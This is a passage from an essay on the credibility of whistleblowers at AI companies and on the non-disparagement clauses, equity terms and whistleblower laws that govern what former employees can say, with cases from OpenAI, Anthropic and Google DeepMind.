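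Hubinger also disclosed more than Coxon had. Coxon had revealed that people at Anthropic were afraid, whereas Hubinger, who was in charge of the relevant research, said he did not think it was on course to succeed. Anthropic issued no response to the resignation, so his posts represent only his own view.

The reply cannot show how widespread the fear is, since it reflects the agreement of one researcher, and only a few others spoke up. Staff who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to join a public argument about whether their work might end the world. The researcher also stated his fears on X under his own name, so he is not an example of someone who admits them only in private. An anonymous survey of all researchers at the large companies would test Coxon's claim much better than collecting posts.

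### An anonymous source and the GPT-4o tests

Some claims made without visible sacrifice have also proved accurate. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* recounts that in 2024 an anonymous source told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Readers could not tell what the source knew or stood to lose, whereas Kokotajlo and Coxon seemed credible because of what they had visibly sacrificed.

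OpenAI's reply supported much of the claim about haste. According to the Sun Journal, a company representative acknowledged that he had known in April that the timing of the tests would be tight. He had gone to the company's leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined.

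The team also held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative said senior executives fully supported the team.

These preparations are a fair defence, because a company that did not care about the results would hardly have paid for rehearsals or kept an older version in reserve. But they also confirm that OpenAI had planned a launch date that left little time for testing, which was the main complaint. The source is still the only evidence for the story about the party.

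### Claims that outsiders cannot settle

Outsiders cannot check Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI fired him over his security memo rather than a leak. His refusal of nearly $1 million suggests that he thought the company had treated him badly, but it does not show why he was fired. A written warning or notes from the meeting might show the reason, if OpenAI or a court released them.

Kokotajlo also recalled telling Altman in a private conversation in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against the risks of its models. He said Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed. Only the two of them can confirm what was said, and people often leave such conversations with different ideas of what they agreed to.

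His forecasts are harder to check. In an earlier job, he had predicted that artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2050, but after seeing how fast AI was improving, he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2027. The newer forecast is still open, and the outcome will not show much about his accuracy. If general intelligence has not arrived by then, he can fairly say that he gave this outcome an even chance. Checking his accuracy would take dozens of forecasts, enough to see whether the events he calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

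More witnesses can strengthen a broad judgement without proving it. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, a former board member who had voted to fire Altman, and an expert on non-profit governance. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reported that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. They had seen the company from different positions and OpenAI's lawyers could question them, so their agreement is stronger evidence than three signatures on an open letter. But the board member had already tried to remove Altman, Musk's side had called Campbell, and reasonable people can disagree about what the mission requires.

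### How far a short list can go

| Claim | What the speaker had at stake | Company's answer | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened vested equity | Kokotajlo expected to lose $1.7 million | It had never taken any | Signed documents confirmed the threat |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | The same | Denied using any OpenAI model | Microsoft confirmed the model, according to Madhyamam, which leaves the approval open |
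| OpenAI broke its promise on computing power | Aschenbrenner refused nearly $1 million, by his account | It had moved the team into wider research | Fortune's sources agreed |
| AI builders fear catastrophe | Coxon lost unvested shares | None from Anthropic | Hubinger agreed in public |
| OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o tests | Unknown, as the source was anonymous | Tight timing, with a fallback plan | The company's own account supports the haste |
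| OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over a memo | Nearly $1 million, by his account | It cited a leak, by his account | Nothing decisive |
| Even chance of general intelligence by 2027 | Kokotajlo's $1.7 million | None | Still open |

The first four claims came from people who accepted a large loss, and all four have held up at least in part. This is weak evidence that such claims are more accurate, because even if only 70% of them were true, four in a row would hold up about one time in four. Two of the four also came from Kokotajlo, so the result partly reflects how careful he is.

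The anonymous claim about GPT-4o also held up, so there is no visible difference in accuracy between costly claims and other claims. A researcher would need about 80 claims of each kind to have a good chance of distinguishing 80% accuracy from 60%.

Claims that a company ran a secret test are easier to confirm than to refute, and more cases would not remove this bias. A single admission can confirm that a test took place, but a denial is weak evidence that it didn't, because the company would probably deny a real test too, as Microsoft did. False claims of this sort therefore tend to remain unproven, while true ones are gradually confirmed. Even if half of all accusations were false, most of those confirmed or refuted might be true.

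Reporters also choose which claims to investigate. A researcher who gives up a large sum of money makes a good story, so reporters look harder for documents and colleagues who can support her. They may never investigate an equally accurate complaint from someone who lost nothing. That alone could make costly claims seem more accurate than claims made at no financial cost.

In each case where the evidence became much stronger, somebody had produced a document, a colleague had spoken or the company had conceded a point, while the speaker's sacrifice stayed the same. Kokotajlo's refusal helped in another way, because it left him free to tell people about the exit agreement, and journalists could then look for the papers.

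How much weight to give a sacrifice matters mainly while people wait for better evidence. They waited less than two weeks after Kokotajlo's comment for better evidence of the threat to equity, but nearly two years for better evidence of the tests in India. During those two years, they had only his word, his colleagues' reported belief and a denial that proved wrong. Once Microsoft confirmed which model it had used, how much he had been willing to lose no longer mattered for judging his claim about the tests.

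## What speaking costs in 2026 and what the law forbids

Daniel Kokotajlo's and Jacob Coxon's claims became easier to judge when other people at the companies added what they knew. Whether others do so in future depends partly on what they would risk by speaking. OpenAI's reversal in 2024 dealt with one of the four risks, the loss of vested equity, and made another, a lawsuit, less likely. It did not address the other two, the loss of unvested equity and informal retaliation.

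### What a leaver still risks

No leading AI company still seems to make vested equity conditional on silence. OpenAI's promise of May 2024 did not mention tender offers, but a month later CNBC reported that the company would treat current and former employees alike in future share sales. That removed most of the threat that former employees who spoke out would be kept from selling their shares. OpenAI has not published the documents that govern its equity, however, and it could reverse the policy at any time before it goes public.

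Resigning early still costs people their unvested equity, but two companies have made the first few months less risky. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abolished its six-month vesting cliff so that new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. xAI had made a similar change earlier that year. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff when Coxon left after four months. At OpenAI he might have kept a small part of his grant, but he would still have lost nearly all of it.

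Lawsuits remain possible because confidentiality clauses are standard and some people are still bound by non-disparagement clauses. Meta has shown that a company may enforce a non-disparagement clause years later. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration over the non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and the arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book. It still became a bestseller, and she testified to the US Senate in April. Meta brought the case despite the risk of publicity, so former employees can't rely on a company's fear of embarrassment to protect them.

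Companies can also interpret confidentiality broadly. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at xAI, posted a ranking of coding models in which he expected xAI's unreleased Grok 3 to come behind several of OpenAI's. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, because it considered the mention of Grok 3 confidential, and he resigned.

Informal retaliation is as hard to measure as it was in 2024. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it has dedicated reporting channels and strict rules against retaliation. But its staff also know what happened to earlier critics. In 2024 Google fired American employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel,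 according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists several Google employees dismissed after raising ethical or scientific objections, and notes that the company often described these cases as security or academic disputes.

The same document records no new whistleblower or retaliation cases at OpenAI between the summer and November of 2025. OpenAI may have improved, or people there may have been keeping quiet.

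Google also keeps paying some employees who leave Google DeepMind in Britain. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* explains that some contracts bar them from joining a rival for up to a year, depending on their length of service and importance. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) describes these terms as financially generous. The terms don't cover criticism, but someone who depends on the remaining payments may prefer to wait before giving an interview.

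| Company | Equity | Non-disparagement after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No cliff since late 2025; staff need a tender offer to sell until the company lists | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024, except in mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | First shares after six months; listed in November 2026, with a staged lock-up | Dropped from standard agreements from June 2024, except in mutual agreements |
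| Google DeepMind | Shares in Alphabet, which staff can sell on the stock exchange once they vest | Lifelong clause in some British contracts, which Google says it will not enforce against leavers; not in new contracts |
| Meta | Listed shares, which staff can sell once they vest | Present in at least one past severance agreement; no current standard terms known to be public |
| xAI | No cliff since 2025 | No standard exit papers known to be public |

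### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Liguori told the BBC that she was breaking hers and Andreas Kirsch posted his on X. Kirsch objected that the clause had no end date and no exemption for protected disclosures.

Some current staff in Britain then found the same ban in their own contracts. Dozens of employees discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised it openly and others posted an emoji of the title of George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and spoke to two employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared consequences from the company. One argued that the public often learns about harm from AI only because insiders talk, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

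On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires to remove the part of the clause that applied after employment. IBTimes UK points out that this leaves existing contracts unchanged, and that new hires still may not disparage Google while they work there. Google did not say whether it would amend the old contracts, which is what the protesting employees want.

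Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish report on the dispute, treats this as the central issue, because a promise not to use a clause is not the same as deleting it. English law reduces the difference a little. If someone relies on a clear promise of this kind, a court will usually not let the other side go back on it where that would be unfair. A researcher who criticises Google while the promise stands is therefore probably safe, but the company can usually withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and she would then have to stop.

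OpenAI's old clause was harsher than Google's because it threatened equity that people had already earned. A Google employee who broke the clause might have to pay damages, but only after Google sued her and proved its loss. OpenAI claimed the power to cancel a former employee's units without going to court.

In other ways Google's clause was more durable than OpenAI's. OpenAI asked people to sign when they were leaving, when they knew they were giving something up and could refuse, as Kokotajlo did. Google put its clause in papers that people signed when they joined or while they worked there. Some forgot it or never noticed it, and by the time they left it was too late to refuse. It is also harder to argue that Google gave nothing in return, since the employee got a job and a salary.

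Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". She also seemed to think that employees can do more than they believe. In an interview with Antoinette Lattouf for Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she distinguished between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She may be right about Google, but she could only learn where the real boundary was by crossing it.

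### What Anthropic said about its own agreements

Anthropic never had a clause like OpenAI's, but it did ask some departing employees to agree to non-disparagement terms. In the summer of 2024, a LessWrong user claimed to know of such agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission, and that since 1 June it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements.

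Anthropic made a narrower promise to people who had already signed. They could say that they had signed, and the company would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised concerns about safety. Mutual agreements stayed in force. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff might therefore still have been bound, unless the company released her individually.

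McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. One former employee objected that his own agreement explicitly forbade him to mention it. McCandlish then explained that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered such confidential agreements.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic, which he left in mid-2022 after six months. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he recalls that he received cash in return. He had no equity for the company to threaten, and he saw nothing shady in the offer. But he thinks he undervalued his freedom to speak and did not seriously consider turning the money down. When he asked Anthropic in 2024 to release him, the company lifted both the non-disparagement clause and the duty to keep it secret.

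A fair offer from Anthropic silenced him as effectively as OpenAI's threat silenced others. Outsiders who saw that he never criticised Anthropic between 2022 and 2024 could not have known that he had promised not to. A fair bargain is better for the person who signs, but the public loses the same information. Anthropic's practice probably affected fewer people than OpenAI's, since companies mostly offer severance to staff they dismiss.

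In October 2024 Anthropic added a version of its promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under that edition, any non-disparagement clause had to allow people to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

### What the law voids and what it leaves alone

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a large AI company and wants to write that the company spends 3% of its research budget on safety and should spend 15%. No law sets a minimum, so the company has done nothing illegal. She is still bound by non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Several laws limit such clauses, but most of those laws protect reports of wrongdoing, and she is complaining about a lawful choice.

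British law comes closest to covering her. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it would stop her making a protected disclosure, while the rest of the term remains in force. For a disclosure to qualify, she must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to somebody's health or safety, so the conduct need not be illegal.

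If she argued that low spending endangers people, a tribunal would look for specific information about a danger, and "3% is too little" is mostly an opinion. She would have a better case if she reported that the company had released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The law sets stricter conditions for telling a newspaper. She must believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must normally have told her employer or a regulator first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The Act relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

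Liguori was in a similar position. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to what Google was openly doing under its military contracts. Section 43J might not have helped her unless those contracts broke a law or her information showed a danger to particular people. One of the Washington Post's anonymous sources doubted that Google could enforce the clause but feared it would frighten colleagues anyway.

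In the United States, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers only reports about securities law, but it applies to private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

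In the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, whistleblowers made a similar accusation to the SEC. According to the Washington Post, they said the company's agreements made staff waive their right to such rewards and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. The SEC does not seem to have made a public decision on the complaint. Even a victory would not have helped our researcher write her article, because the rule does not cover disclosures to a newspaper. She could report her company to the SEC, whatever she had signed, if it had falsely told investors that it spent 15% on safety. If it had told them nothing about that spending, she would have no breach to report.

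American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 case about a hospital, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 but did not endorse the wider rule, so the rule may not last. The protection also excludes managers and supervisors, and many senior researchers supervise others. Our researcher would have to show that the safety budget was a matter of working conditions. She might succeed if her team was overworked for lack of staff, but she would probably fail if her concern was the danger to humanity.

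California requires an employer offering a separation agreement to tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer and to give her at least five business days to decide. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 was about as short as this law allows. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days when they waive claims of age discrimination, but few of OpenAI's researchers were that old. The federal rule may be why a professional drafter told Zvi Mowshowitz that 21 days was more typical.

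California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is less clear about former employees. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, but not to the press.

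A budget of 3% is not a specific danger. But if her company had promised 15% in its safety framework, spending 3% could break the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Employees can therefore legally report more at a company that makes detailed promises than at one that promises nothing.

From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers former workers, no contract can waive its protection, and people may go public if the authorities fail to act or if there is an imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach. The Act obliges companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so she could report that her company was failing to do this and mention its low spending as a reason, though the low spending alone would not be enough.

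The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help her more than any federal law now does. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former workers who report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if the company had broken no law. No contract could waive that right. She would still need to describe a specific danger, and the bill covers reports to federal authorities, Congress and her employer, but not articles. Inhumain's *AI Whistleblower Protection* (2026), an anonymous web page, listed at least three such bills in Congress by February 2026, none of which had passed. There is no sign that Grassley's bill has become law since.

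| Rule | Who may receive the report | Does it protect her complaint about lawful spending? | What would strengthen her case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 43J (UK) | Employer or regulator; press under stricter conditions | Probably not | Information that shows a danger to health or safety |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | The SEC | No | A false statement to investors |
| Labour law (US) | Colleagues, unions and sometimes the public | Doubtful | A link to working conditions |
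| SB 53 (California) | Officials and people inside the company | No | A specific catastrophic danger, or a broken promise in the safety framework |
| AI Act, Article 87 (EU) | Employer or authorities; public in some cases | No | A breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, US) | Federal authorities, Congress or employer | Probably not | A substantial and specific danger, even without a breach |

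None of these laws clearly lets her publish the sentence she wants to write. She can publish it safely only if the company waives its non-disparagement clause and the 3% figure is already public.

### What critics have asked companies to change

In June 2024, current and former AI company employees made four demands in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A company should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". It should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It should support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

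The phrase about hindering benefits covers more than cancelling equity. A company that barred a critic from a tender offer would let her keep her units but would hinder her from selling them. The letter did not ask companies to protect unvested shares, so someone in Coxon's position would have lost his even if his company had followed it.

The first demand would let our researcher publish her opinion. She would need the fourth to publish an internal figure, and companies have better reasons to resist the fourth. A safety researcher may know how a model was trained, what its weaknesses are and how to get round its safeguards. If each employee could decide when the internal channels had failed, one bad judgement could help a competitor or a criminal. The signatories accepted part of this argument, and wrote that people should use a good anonymous process first, once one existed.

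The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies used the same argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections, saying these could expose trade secrets. The argument is weaker against reports to officials than against publication, because since 2016 American law has allowed people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer when reporting a suspected breach of the law.

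The best case for a non-disparagement clause is for fired employees. A fired employee may give a one-sided account of what happened, and the company often cannot answer without revealing private facts about her or her colleagues. Paying her not to complain about the dismissal seems reasonable. But a clause limited to the dismissal would not need to cover her views on the company's safety work five years later, or forbid her to mention that she had signed it.

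Spider's Web adds that criticising their employer does not make employees impartial judges. They may misjudge a risk, miss part of the context or disagree with a lawful decision. All of that is true of our researcher, so readers have good reason to doubt her article and the company has good reason to publish a reply. But it does not justify preventing her from writing the article, since the same could be said of the company's own statements about safety.

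AIWI has concentrated on a more modest remedy. Since July 2025 it has asked companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, a request backed by more than 35 signatories. AIWI argues that neither staff nor the public can otherwise tell whether the internal channels work. OpenAI had already published its policy after the 2024 scandal, and in January 2026 it released a revised version, which it says protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has published its policy for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI still wanted to know how this policy fits with the company's others, which outside partners it covers, and on what legal basis Anthropic calls such reports protected.

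Publishing a policy is easy for a company and helps employees learn their rights without asking a manager, but it cannot make managers act on the concerns they hear. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's essay, describes a proposal about military uses of AI that reached Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to the essay, the proposal then went unaddressed until Google signed its deal with the Pentagon.

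Job applicants who ask to see the exit papers before accepting an offer could negotiate better terms than departing employees can. A company competing for a researcher has good reason to remove a clause she dislikes, but much less once she has resigned.

### If speaking cost nothing

People who value testimony because the speaker sacrificed something to give it might worry that these remedies would make it worthless. If no critic had anything to lose, outsiders could no longer use that sacrifice to tell serious accusations from careless ones.

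In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, former employees made 250 true accusations and 125 false ones when speaking was free. When speaking was costly and the cost deterred false accusers more, they made 50 true accusations and 10 false ones. Suppose reporters have time to investigate 60 accusations. When speaking is costly, they can check all of them and confirm 50. When it is free, they can check only 60 of the 375, and if they choose at random they will confirm about 40. The public would be slightly worse informed when speaking is free, because reporters would waste time on false accusations.

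The advantage disappears once reporters can investigate more than 75 accusations, since two thirds of 75 is 50 and the costly world has only 50 true accusations. Reporting on AI companies is probably well past that point. AIWI found only sixteen cases in a year of insiders raising concerns anonymously through journalists, and reporters could presumably have looked into many more.

The remedies would leave much of the penalty for speaking in place. A researcher who resigned in protest would still lose her unvested shares, and some employers would still avoid her. She could also choose to make a financial sacrifice, as Coxon did when he pledged the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations. A voluntary sacrifice lets a critic show that she is serious without silencing colleagues with children and mortgages. But it favours the rich, and if donations became customary, people might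 distrust critics who could not afford one.

A sworn statement avoids this problem. Todor Markov and Mira Murati both risked prosecution if they knowingly lied about OpenAI under oath. Liars have much more to fear from a perjury charge than honest witnesses do, so an oath meets Spence's condition much better than forfeited equity does. But an oath doesn't deter a witness who is sincerely wrong, and it is of little use for forecasts, because nobody can prove they are lies.
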